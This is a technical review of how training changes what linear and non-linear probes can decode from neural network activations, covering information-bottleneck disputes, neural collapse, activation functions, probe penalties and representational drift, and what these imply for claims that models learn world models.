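Most of these studies estimated a quantity that could not have changed. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that tanh never gives two different numbers the same output. A tanh network without internal noise therefore keeps different inputs distinct, except at certain weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. This makes $I(X;T)$ infinite for continuous inputs, and 12 bits both before and after training for the 4,096 patterns of the original experiment. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of the field, calls estimating $I(X;T)$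 in such networks "problematic, if not futile".

A small weight change can undo exact merging in the XOR network. If the first trained unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.01a+b)$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the activations (1, 0) and (1.01, 0). The activations again contain all of the Shannon information about $a$, and a classifier with a threshold at $h_1 = 1.005$ classifies $a$ correctly for all four inputs. But the $R^2$ of linear regression is still only about 0.5, and a little noise in the activations would stop the threshold from reliably separating (0, 1) from (1, 0).

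Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding random noise to every hidden unit, during both training and measurement. On handwritten digits, networks with noise of size 0.1 made 51 errors on average, compared with 50 without noise. In the noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training, when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. They found the same clustering in networks without noise and showed that the binned estimates had been tracking it. The compression phase therefore reflects a real change in the activations, but it moves them close together rather than to the same point. How much this impairs a probe depends on noise, the amount of data, and any penalty on the probe's weights.

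Lorenzen and colleagues removed the problem another way, by rounding every activation to one of a small number of values while the network was running. Different inputs could then produce identical activations, and the information could be computed exactly. In all their experiments, the output layer lost information about the input late in training. Among the hidden layers, only the last one did so in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. In networks with many units per layer, even coarse rounding left too many possible combinations of values for different inputs to share one.

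ReLU layers can merge inputs without any rounding. If all of a layer's units are at zero for two inputs, its output is the same for both, and a slight change to the weights won't undo this. This fits Spiridonov and colleagues' finding that a random AlexNet layer loses about as much as the trained one once its units are active as rarely as the trained layer's. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) avoids the infinities by recording only which units are on, which gives each input one of finitely many labels. But it uses these labels to measure information about the correct answer, not how much of the input a layer has discarded.

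### Irrelevant inputs

Measuring the total information about the input can hide losses of information about particular features. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network, for which they could calculate the information exactly once they assumed a fixed amount of noise. The target depended on only 30 of the network's 100 inputs. Information about the whole input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning to use the other 30.

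Of the results in this dispute, this one is closest to the experiments with letters and shapes, where features irrelevant to the label became harder to decode. It agrees with the bottleneck theory's central idea, that a network discards what the task doesn't need, but not with the claim that compression happens in a separate phase after fitting. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) likewise reports that compression can occur during learning even with ReLU, on a task that mixes relevant and irrelevant information, but it found no clear link between compression and performance on new data.

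### Neural collapse and what survives it

The extreme form of this clustering is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears in the last hidden layer if training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly. One measure of it is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the differences within classes become negligible beside the differences between them. The class averages also spread out until each is equally far from all the others. If the collapse were complete, the last layer would reveal the class and nothing else.

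Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether neural collapse is complete. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels until the usual signs of neural collapse appeared. Within each of the five clusters, the activations still formed two smaller clusters, one for each original class. To measure how much had survived, they used an automatic clustering method to split each pair in two, without looking at the original labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting ten groups. The classifier identified the ten original classes in the test images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

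Shrinking all the differences within a class by a factor of 1,000 takes $\mathrm{NC}_1$ almost to zero, but a linear probe can compensate with weights that are 1,000 times larger, as long as nothing limits their size and the activations are free of noise. In addition, probe scores come from held-out images, where neural collapse may not occur. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on the training images and another that found it on new images too.

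Their experiment doesn't show that irrelevant features survive, though. Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so a network that recognises "airplane or dog" has to detect each one before it can group them under one label. Yang and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, but a linear probe on a random ResNet-18 would almost certainly fall far short of 93%. The training gap for the original classes is therefore probably large and positive, even though the labels never distinguished the two classes in a pair. Colour is different, because a network can recognise a triangle without working out its colour.

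### Tanh networks and ReLU networks

The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appears when researchers use probes instead of estimating information. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs from four randomly placed clusters, two labeled 0 and two labeled 1. They then tested whether a linear classifier could decode the other ways of dividing the clusters into pairs, which the network had not learned to output.

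These other groupings were easy to decode from both kinds of network throughout training, but their decoding accuracy fell in the tanh networks and rose in the ReLU networks. The trained label became easier to decode in both. So whether training made a property that the output didn't need easier or harder to decode depended on the activation function.

The reason lies in how each unit learns. If $w$ is a unit's list of incoming weights and $f$ is its activation function, gradient descent changes the weights by an amount proportional to

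$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the output's error on input $x_i$ multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. The slope $f'$ determines how strongly each input affects the unit.

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, share a label, and a unit starts with $w \cdot x_1 = 2$ and $w \cdot x_2 = -0.1$. A ReLU unit has slope 1 at the first value and 0 at the second, so it learns only from $x_1$ and comes to respond to it even more strongly. Other units specialise in $x_2$ in the same way, so the layer preserves the difference between the two inputs. A tanh unit has slopes of 0.07 and 0.99, so it learns mostly from $x_2$ until it responds to both inputs about equally. When all the units do this, the layer reflects the label but loses much of the difference between inputs that share it.

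To check whether the flat ends of tanh were responsible, Alleman and colleagues gave ReLU a second flat end by capping its output at 1. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Making ReLU a straight line around zero, as tanh nearly is, had only a modest effect. Saxe and colleagues also traced the compression phase to a function that flattens at both ends, but their explanation, unlike this one, depends on bins.

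The contrast had limits. When the four clusters formed an XOR problem, neither tanh nor ReLU networks could make their hidden layer resemble the label, because a single layer can't merge both pairs of opposite corners and still keep the two pairs apart. (The XOR network above merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) but leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1), which also share a label, far apart.) Adding a lot of noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. In a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, the activation function had the same kind of effect on how closely the last layer resembled the labels, but the size of the effect varied.

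AlexNet and ResNet-50 both use ReLU, yet Spiridonov and colleagues measured a clear loss in AlexNet, and Hermann and Lampinen saw irrelevant features decline in both networks. So the way ReLU units specialise doesn't always preserve the input's structure in deep networks. Four well-separated clusters may also be an unusually easy case, since a few specialised units per cluster are enough to preserve every possible grouping.

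### Lazy and rich training

These changes can happen only if training alters the hidden layers. Suppose we freeze a random hidden layer and train only the output weights. The network may well learn its task if the layer is wide enough, but the training gap for every property in that layer is exactly zero.

Very wide networks can come close to this even when all their weights are free to change. Consider a network with $n$ hidden units and the output

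$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x),$$

where the activations and the outgoing weights $v_i$ have a typical size of 1. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent moves all the units in helpful directions, so their contributions add up. If each activation changes by $1/\sqrt n$, the total change in the output is $n \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n} = 1$. With 10,000 units, each activation needs to move by only about 0.01. A probe that spread its weight over many units before training would still give almost the same answers afterwards. Researchers call this lazy training, and it predicts a training gap close to zero for any property that such a probe could already read.

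In rich training, also called feature learning, the activations change substantially. Replacing $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ in the formula is enough to cause this. Each activation then has to change by about 1, as much as its original size, because $n \times \tfrac{1}{n} \times 1 = 1$. Starting from small weights has a similar effect. The network can learn its task with either kind of training, so we can't tell from good performance which kind took place.

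The declines in AlexNet and ResNet-50 show that their upper layers were not in the lazy regime. But rich training does not always produce a negative gap. In the ReLU networks that Alleman and colleagues trained, the hidden units reorganised considerably, yet the groupings that the output did not need became easier to decode.

### Features that the task needs

Discarding can't explain a decline in information that the output actually carries. The output $\hat Y$ depends on the input only through the hidden layer $T$, so for any property $Z$ of the input, the data processing inequality gives

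$$I(Z;T) \ge I(Z;\hat Y).$$

In the XOR network, the output alone gives no information about $a$, so this lower limit is zero. Training can therefore discard $a$, but it must preserve the XOR.

"Needed" has to mean more than "useful for predicting the label". In the experiments on coloured shapes, when shape and colour each gave the label, the network could rely on colour alone, and shape became harder to decode even though it predicted the label perfectly. The explanation can cover this case, but it becomes circular if a feature counts as unneeded just because it became harder to decode. An independent test would be to change only the shape in an image and check whether the output changes.

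The loss also covers only the training examples. When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained their networks on 5% of the input patterns, the compression phase removed a significant amount of information about the correct label, measured over all 4,096 patterns. They compared this to overfitting. A network can fit a small training set while discarding information it needs for new inputs. The decline at early time steps in the network that decoded a macaque's reach may be similar, since the gap between training and test accuracy widened there too.

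The network trained on the Kalman filtering task is harder to explain this way. To estimate the hidden quantity, a network needs past measurements only for what they imply about that quantity's current value and about the noise level. If training discarded whatever the output didn't need, the individual measurements should have become harder to decode, while the posterior should have remained decodable. Instead, past measurements became easier to decode and the posterior became harder.

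Suppose a network's output demonstrably depends on a feature, on the same inputs the probe uses, but the probe decodes that feature less well than it did before training. The hidden layer must hold at least as much information about the feature as can be recovered from the output. If the probe recovers less than that, the missing information is still in the activations, in a form the later layers can use but the probe can't decode.

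## Second explanation: the information stays but becomes harder to read

Training can make a property of the input harder to decode without removing it from the network, and each way this could happen needs its own test. Training may mix the property with others, so that only a non-linear function can recover it. It may encode the property along a direction in which the activations barely vary, where many probes miss it. Or the property may end up in a layer, position or time step that nobody is probing.

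### A property mixed with others

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Suppose a layer starts out holding $(a, b)$, and the network has to output both the product $ab$ and $b$ itself. Training might change the layer so that its two units hold exactly those numbers:

$$h_1 = ab, \qquad h_2 = b.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
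| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The network hasn't lost $a$, because $h_1 h_2 = ab^2 = a$. But $a$ is uncorrelated with each unit, so a linear regression for $a$ now has an $R^2$ of 0, down from 1. The best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right, so someone who measured accuracy would report a fall from 100% to 75%. A non-linear probe with two hidden units still recovers $a$ exactly:

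$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 - h_2) - 1.$$

This is the coin-flip example again, except that the output now depends on both units, so the network can't drop either. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT behaves like $a$.

Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, in several languages.

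Physical variables can end up mixed in a similar way. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on videos of a swinging rod. The network compresses two consecutive frames into a short list of numbers, the code, and learns to predict each code from the one before, without reconstructing any images. A pendulum's state consists of its angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. When the code was limited to two numbers, the best network arranged its codes much like polar coordinates, with the angle as the direction from the centre and the angular velocity as the distance from it.

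An idealised version shows what this does to a linear probe. Let the code be

$$(z_1, z_2) = (r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta), \qquad r = \omega + c,$$

where the constant $c$ keeps $r$ positive. If all angles are equally likely at every velocity, $r$ is uncorrelated with both numbers and a linear probe for the velocity has an $R^2$ of 0. Yet $r = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$, so the code determines the velocity exactly. (A real pendulum spends more time at some angles than others, so the true score needn't be exactly 0.)

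The loss does little to discourage codes that keep the input's information in a form that is harder to read. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves a code equally informative about the next code, and a weak extra term in the loss fixes only the overall scale and centre of the codes.

Martini and colleagues compared two probes for the angle. One trains only a linear readout of 512 random non-linear features of the code. The other is a small neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives their typical errors over ten training runs.

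| Numbers in the code | Runs | Random features, linear readout | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best | 1.62° | 0.28° |
| 2 | Average | 15.79° | 13.49° |
| 8 | Best | 0.17° | 0.20° |
| 8 | Average | 0.20° | 0.23° |

In the best run with a two-number code, the neural-network probe's error was about a sixth of the other probe's. With eight numbers, this advantage disappeared. The wider code still varied in only about two dimensions, so the extra room seems to have let the network being probed arrange the same two variables so that they were easier to read. Average results for the two-number code are poor with either probe because training failed to find a good arrangement in some runs.

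The simpler probe reads fixed non-linear features of the code, so it is not linear in the code itself. A plain linear probe might have done poorly even at width 8, where the angle was not linearly separable along the two directions with the most variance. Martini and colleagues also didn't probe untrained networks. Their result shows that a narrow layer can hold a variable in curved coordinates, but not that training changed it from a more readable form.

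Researchers can test for mixing by comparing the training gap under a linear and a non-linear probe. If only the linear probe's gap is negative, training has rearranged the information. But the non-linear probe needs a control task, because it can also memorise. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports such a control for a two-layer probe on language models. Without the control, the researchers would have wrongly counted six object-colour cases as decodable, one in each of the six models.

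For single layers of image classifiers, the test mostly provides evidence against mixing, because the gap that Spiridonov and colleagues measured rarely changed sign when they added a non-linear decoder.

### A property with too little variance

A linear probe can also miss a property that is stored linearly, if the activations barely vary with it. Suppose one activation is $h = s\,a$, where $a$ is now any property with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ sets how strongly the activation varies with it. Ridge regression, a common way to fit probes, chooses the weight $w$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

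$$\mathbb E\left[(a - wh)^2\right] + \lambda w^2.$$

The best weight is $w = s/(s^2 + \lambda)$, which gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2 + \lambda}\right)^2.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the score is about 0.9999 at $s = 1$ and 0.36 at $s = 0.05$. If training shrinks $s$ from 1 to 0.05, the training gap is about −0.64. No information is lost, since $20h$ is still exactly $a$. But the penalty on large weights reduces the probe's weight from 20 to 4, so the probe predicts $0.2a$.

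That prediction is perfectly correlated with the true value but too small. Researchers would therefore find no change if they measured correlation instead of $R^2$, or if they tested only whether $a$ was positive.

Several routine choices affect how large this effect is:

- **Sample size.** Software often adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their average. A penalty of 100 then acts like $\lambda = 0.01$ with 10,000 examples and like $\lambda = 0.0001$ with a million. At $s = 0.05$, the larger sample raises $R^2$ from 0.36 to about 0.999.
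- **Training time.** A probe fitted by gradient descent learns slowly from small activations, even without a penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1, a starting weight of zero and half the squared error as the loss, 1,000 steps give an $R^2$ of about 0.39 at $s = 0.05$ and almost exactly 1 at $s = 1$.
- **Overall scale.** If the trained network's activations are all ten times smaller than the untrained network's, the same penalty restricts the probe far more on the trained network. If they are ten times larger, the bias runs the other way and can hide a real loss.

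Rescaling every activation to unit variance solves the problem when one unit carries the property by itself, but it can fail when several share it. Suppose $b$ is another property with unit variance, independent of $a$, and two units hold

$$h_1 = b + 0.05a, \qquad h_2 = b - 0.05a.$$

Each unit already has a variance of almost exactly 1, so rescaling the units has practically no effect. The property can be computed exactly as $a = 10(h_1 - h_2)$, but a probe with $\lambda = 0.01$ reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.56.

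A better test is to fit the probe without a penalty. Ordinary linear regression gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the activations, so shrinking a direction can't affect those predictions. If removing the penalty closes the gap, low variance was responsible. This test requires many more examples than activations, which is often impossible in the early layers of an image classifier. The next best option is to tune the penalty separately for each network on held-out data.

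Shrinking is harmless only if the direction contains nothing else. If $h = s\,a$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best possible linear $R^2$ falls from 0.998 at $s = 1$ to 0.5 at $s = 0.05$, with or without a penalty. The network's later layers receive the same noise, so the information has become less available to them too.

### Does training shrink directions?

Training plausibly reduces the share of the variance that goes to properties the output doesn't need. Weight decay favours the properties a network outputs, as in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, but nothing comparable supports the other properties. Many networks also contain normalisation layers that hold the total variance roughly constant, so when some directions grow, others must shrink.

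In the simulation, two of the 1,024 directions held 99.57% of the variance. If normalisation fixed the total variance at 1 per unit, the other directions would have an average variance of about 0.004. That corresponds to $s \approx 0.07$, so the value of 0.05 in the example is plausible.

More direct evidence comes from Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*. Billa trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and also studied three Pythia language models. At many points during training, Billa measured the effective dimension of the activations with a score called RankMe:

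$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a table with one row of activations per example. If the activations vary equally in two directions, RankMe is 2. If one direction then shrinks to a twentieth of the other, RankMe falls to about 1.2, although the activations still vary in both.

RankMe dropped sharply in every model soon after training began. In the Pythia models, it fell by 50–90% within the first 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered. In the models trained on the eight tasks, it fell the most in the layers nearest the output. In an eight-layer model trained on modular arithmetic, for example, it fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. After the models had learned a task, RankMe recovered in the middle layers but stayed low in the last layer.

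So a probe with a fixed penalty could underestimate what a layer holds early in training, and could keep doing so in the last layer. Billa didn't test this. The study's probes predicted the correct next token of the answer, which training makes easier to decode, rather than input features that the answer doesn't need.

Those probes do show that some information can stay readable when the effective dimension is low. At the last checkpoint before the models could do a task reliably, the probes identified the correct token with 70–99% accuracy. But the probes had to identify only one token at a time, while the models had to produce the whole answer, so the comparison exaggerates how much information the models had but couldn't yet output. The probe scores are also rather noisy because each task had only 200 examples, split into training and test sets.

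### A property held elsewhere

A probe usually reads one layer at one position or time step, and how much information the network can hold elsewhere depends on its architecture. In a plain feed-forward network, later layers can't recover a property that a whole layer has lost. In a transformer, attention lets each position copy information from earlier ones, so a fact can stay at the position of the word that stated it until a later position uses it. A recurrent network that gets a new observation at every step can read a visible property from the current observation instead of carrying it over from earlier steps. An LSTM also stores information in its cell state, which a probe on the hidden state doesn't read directly.

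*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a simple example. Dingeto trained eight-layer transformers on 120,000 artificial stories and probed the same position in the middle of each story. Every story mentions a name, a place and an object before that position, but only the name comes up again afterwards. At the probed position, a linear probe could fully decode the name but only partly decode the place and the object. A probe would probably find the place and object at the positions of their own words, but carrying them forward would not have helped the model predict the rest of the story.

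This could produce a negative training gap. In a random transformer, a late position may contain a little information about every earlier token, and training could make attention selective enough to remove information that isn't needed there. But training can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the starting cell of the maze.

A property can also become readable in a later layer. Dingeto studied explanations of activations in Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B. A network called the verbalizer had turned each activation into a sentence, and many details in these sentences were false. For 316 false details, Dingeto used two readouts to check whether the correct word ranked among the 50 most likely words in the vocabulary. One readout applied the model's own output layer directly to the hidden activations, and the other was a ridge probe.

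At the layer that the explanations described, the model's output layer ranked the correct word in the top 50 in 0.6% of cases, and the ridge probe did so in 4.7%. Six layers later, the figures were 10.1% and 6.0%. Some details had therefore moved into a form that suits the model's output layer better than the probe. But neither readout found most of the details at the tested position in any layer.

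Researchers can test for relocation by probing the other places where the information might be. In a transformer, they can probe all positions of one layer together, because a property stored at an earlier position is still in the layer as a whole. In a recurrent network, they can probe later time steps, as in the experiment on a macaque's reach.

### Drift and loss

A probe can also fail because training has changed the coordinates of a layer. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose training rotates a layer from $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. A probe fitted before the rotation to read $a$ from the first activation now outputs $-b$, and its $R^2$ drops from 1 to −1. A probe refitted after the rotation has an $R^2$ of 1 again. A refitted ridge regression also does as well as it did before, since a rotation doesn't change how large the weights have to be.

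The training gap compares two probes, each fitted to its own network, so a rotation can't cause it. But researchers who fit a probe once and keep using it can easily mistake drift for a loss of information.

Dingeto observed drift of this kind. Readouts fitted to a small transformer fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. They also failed on networks trained from different random weights, for all six pairs of networks. Dingeto then fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the new activations to the old ones, using about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The old readouts then worked again in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and the rest required stretching or shrinking some directions. So the drift included the kind of change that can distort the results of a refitted probe with a penalty,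 though here the information was clearly intact.

Larger language models show the same pattern. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that detect things like private data in a model's activations, after the model had been trained further. The probes needed repair in 111 of 216 combinations, and realigning the activations without labels was enough in all 111. The probe for private data dropped most, with its AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) falling by 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

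In another experiment, Dingeto used a second network, the reconstructor, to turn the verbalizer's sentences back into activations, and trained the transformer to bring its own activations closer to these reconstructions. The transformer predicted text as well as before, but the details of the stories became harder to decode at every training strength tested. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, and Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone.

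The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Dingeto's probes were linear, so they can't exclude mixing. The training objective also reduces variation that the reconstruction misses, and a probe with a penalty can fail to detect information in a direction that has only shrunk. The result does rule out drift as the whole explanation, but it came from an unusual training objective, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does the same.

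Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M is closer to ordinary training. Dingeto first trained the model with extra linear readouts that kept 64 chosen words decodable, much like the probe term in the Flappy Bird experiment. Dingeto then continued training on next-word prediction alone and fitted new ridge probes at each checkpoint. The table gives the AUC for detecting whether each word had occurred recently, averaged over two groups of words.

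| Steps without the extra readouts | Model trained with them | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 / 0.992 | 0.768 / 0.796 |
| 250 | 0.827 / 0.849 | 0.769 / 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 / 0.812 | 0.770 / 0.793 |

Next-word prediction did not maintain the added decodability, most of which disappeared within 250 steps. The same happened with text from the original training distribution, so the switch to new text did not cause the loss. Applying the extra readouts at every tenth step preserved much of the gain.

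Refitting the probes rules out only drift here. The probes were linear and used the same penalty at every checkpoint, so the information could have remained in a form they read less well. The words were also still in the text at their own positions, so the model could have looked them up without keeping a record at the probed position. The scores started at a level that Dingeto had raised artificially and fell towards that of an ordinary trained model, so this is not a negative training gap.

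### Probes that never adapt

A fixed readout can still be useful if interpreted correctly. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, drew 256 random lists of weights before training and kept them fixed. Each list turns a layer's activations into a single number, $q = w \cdot h$. They tracked how strongly these numbers were related to each example's difficulty, defined as the fully trained network's error on it, and compared the results with those from ridge probes refitted at every checkpoint.

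The table gives the squared correlation with difficulty before and after training, averaged over five networks per task.

| Task | Fixed random projections | Refitted ridge probe |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.0019 → 0.0023 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in a missing part of an image | 0.0007 → 0.0048 | 0.062 → 0.201 |
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |

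In image classification, training made difficulty much easier to decode with a refitted probe, whose rank correlation rose from 0.174 to 0.512. The rank correlation for the fixed projections fell slightly, from 0.070 to 0.047. Someone with only the fixed projections might have concluded that training had made difficulty less accessible.

The low scores of the fixed projections are expected. In a layer with 192 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, one of which encodes the property exactly, a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 1, but a random projection has an average squared correlation with the property of only 1/192, or about 0.005. If the variance along the property's direction shrinks, this average falls, while an unpenalised probe still has an $R^2$ of 1. The scores of random projections therefore mostly reflect the property's share of the variance, somewhat as reverse predictivity does.

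The classification result fits the idea that variance and decodability can change separately. But it is an analogy for a negative training gap rather than an example, because difficulty is not an input feature and the refitted probe improved.

### What each probe should find

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for probes refitted on the trained network, compared with the same probes on the untrained one. It assumes that the probes have enough data and that the property was linearly readable in the untrained network.

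| What training did | Linear probe, fixed penalty | Linear probe, no penalty | Non-linear probe, no penalty | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded the property | Falls | Falls | Falls | No probe recovers it anywhere in the layer |
| Mixed it with others | Falls | Falls | No change | A control task rules out memorisation |
| Shrank its variance | Falls | No change | No change, if fully trained | The gap closes after tuning or removing the penalty |
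| Moved it elsewhere | Falls | Falls | Falls | Probes succeed at another position or time step |
| Only rotated the layer | No change | No change | No change | The old probe fails, but a map without labels repairs it |

No probe at a single position can distinguish a property that has moved from one that the network has discarded. Real networks may also combine several of these changes. If the two units from the first example held $0.05ab$ and $b$, a linear probe would fail at any penalty, and a non-linear probe would need large weights or long training.

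If the non-linear probe's score falls too, simple mixing becomes less likely, because a small neural network easily recovers a product of two numbers. More complicated mixing is still possible. Suppose 20 activations are each $+1$ or $-1$, all combinations are equally likely, and the property is the product of all 20. The layer completely determines the property, but the product of any smaller group of activations is uncorrelated with it, so even a polynomial probe of degree 19 does no better than chance. A small neural network trained on 10,000 examples, which cover less than 1% of the more than one million combinations, would almost certainly fail too, although an algorithm designed to look for products could find the rule from a few dozen examples.

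A trained network is unlikely to store anything it uses in such a hard-to-read form, because its later layers would have the same trouble reading it. It therefore seems sensible to give a non-linear probe at least as many layers as the network has between the probed layer and its output. If the output depends on the property itself, a decoder of that size can extract it, because the remaining layers already do. Training the probe may still fail to find that decoder, since the probe usually has far less training data than the network had.

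Kalburge and Lengyel used a non-linear probe on the Kalman filtering network, so a simple product code is a poor explanation for why the posterior became harder to decode. Low variance is harder to rule out, because a non-linear probe trained by gradient descent also learns slowly from small activations. An easy check would be to rescale all directions of the 13-unit hidden state to equal variance and refit the probe.

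## What this means for claims that a model has learned a world model

Researchers use probe scores to argue both that networks have learned world models and that they haven't. Informally, a network has a world model if it keeps track of whatever produces its data, such as a game board or a street map, instead of relying only on surface patterns. Probe scores from untrained networks weaken both arguments.

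### Arguing from a readable state

The positive argument usually goes like this:

1. A probe can decode the state of the environment from the trained network's activations.
2. The probe could not do this unless the network had learned to represent that state.
3. Therefore, the network has learned to represent that state.

Premise 2 is false whenever a probe does just as well on the same network with random weights. This was the case for the network that designs molecules, where training barely changed the probe scores.

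*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a related requirement. It says a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations, such as a linear one, gives a simplified description of the world. The network has learned that world model only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. This rules out some impressive-looking results, such as word vectors that encode the relation between a country and its capital as a direction, because a linear summary of how often words occur together already does roughly the same.

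Their baseline is the raw input, which can lead to a different conclusion than using an untrained network as the baseline. On the SVG-World cartoons, pretraining made positions easier to decode from DINOv3, so the training gap was positive. But a linear probe did even better on the raw pixels, so the positions fail the requirement. Conversely, a wide random layer lets a linear probe predict $x^2$ from $x$, which no linear function of $x$ can do, so $x^2$ meets the requirement before any training. The probe score should beat both baselines to show that a network learned to represent something.

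### Arguing from an unreadable state

The negative argument concerns an explicit world model, meaning an internal record of the environment's state that simple readouts can recover and that the network itself uses:

1. If the network had learned an explicit world model, state variables would be easier to decode than they were before training.
2. They are not easier to decode.
3. Therefore, the network has not learned an explicit world model.

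Premise 1 is wrong, although the conclusion follows from the premises and the Flappy Bird result makes it tempting. A property can be readable without being more readable than it was before training. If the untrained baseline for a ball's position is already close to 1, training may teach the later layers to use the position for every prediction without changing the score. The trained network would then use a readable record of the position, but the training gap would be about zero. The gap can even be negative while the properties stay easy to decode, as it was for ResNet-50 on 3D Shapes.

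Premise 2 depends on what the researchers probed for, how and where. They may have chosen the wrong variables, as when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. If the network has mixed a variable with others, a failed linear probe shows only that there is no linear record of it. If the variable's variance has shrunk, a probe with a penalty on large weights may fail to recover a linear record that exists. The record may also be in a layer or at a time step that they didn't probe.

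The argument that a model has not learned a world model is much stronger when probes have low accuracy on the untrained network, leaving room for improvement, and when several kinds of probe fail at every position where the information could be stored. Even then, the argument applies only to the variables the researchers tested.

### Can anything count against an explicit world model?

A good reply to all these objections is that if a defender can always suggest other variables, a stronger probe or another layer, then no result could show that a network lacks an explicit world model, and the word "explicit" excludes nothing.

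Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that if any function of the activations counts as a readout, one can pick a function at random and call whatever it computes a model of the world. Every network would then have a world model. They therefore require both the readout and the map from the world to the model's variables to be simple. For a messy world, they can only suggest that a person should be able to understand the map, a standard they admit is vague.

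Researchers need to commit to a set of variables and a family of probes before looking at the results. They can still revise that choice afterwards, as long as the revision leads to a new prediction that could fail. For example, changing the labels in Othello-GPT from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" implied that linear probes and interventions would work with the new labels, and they did.

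The definition can also be too strict. Kutluozen and colleagues' definition of a linear world model requires the chosen properties to account for nearly all the variance in the activations. A language model that tracked a chess game perfectly while also tracking grammar would fail that test.

### Correct behaviour without a readable record

A network can act as if it had a world model even if nobody can find one inside it. Researchers often call this an implicit world model and test for it through behaviour alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think behaviour isn't enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a huge table, but they don't find it helpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

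A more practical worry is that the network has learned shortcuts, rules that work on the training data without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

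Shortcuts and explicit records can also coexist, since a network might use many narrow rules to work out an accurate board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites two findings about Othello-GPT that needn't conflict. One study found that the network's linear board representation has a causal role, and another found that its world model is fragmented.

### Behavioural tests

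Vafa and colleagues developed tests that the random player fails. They assume the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered such a world if, after any legal sequence of moves, it can produce exactly the continuations the rules allow.

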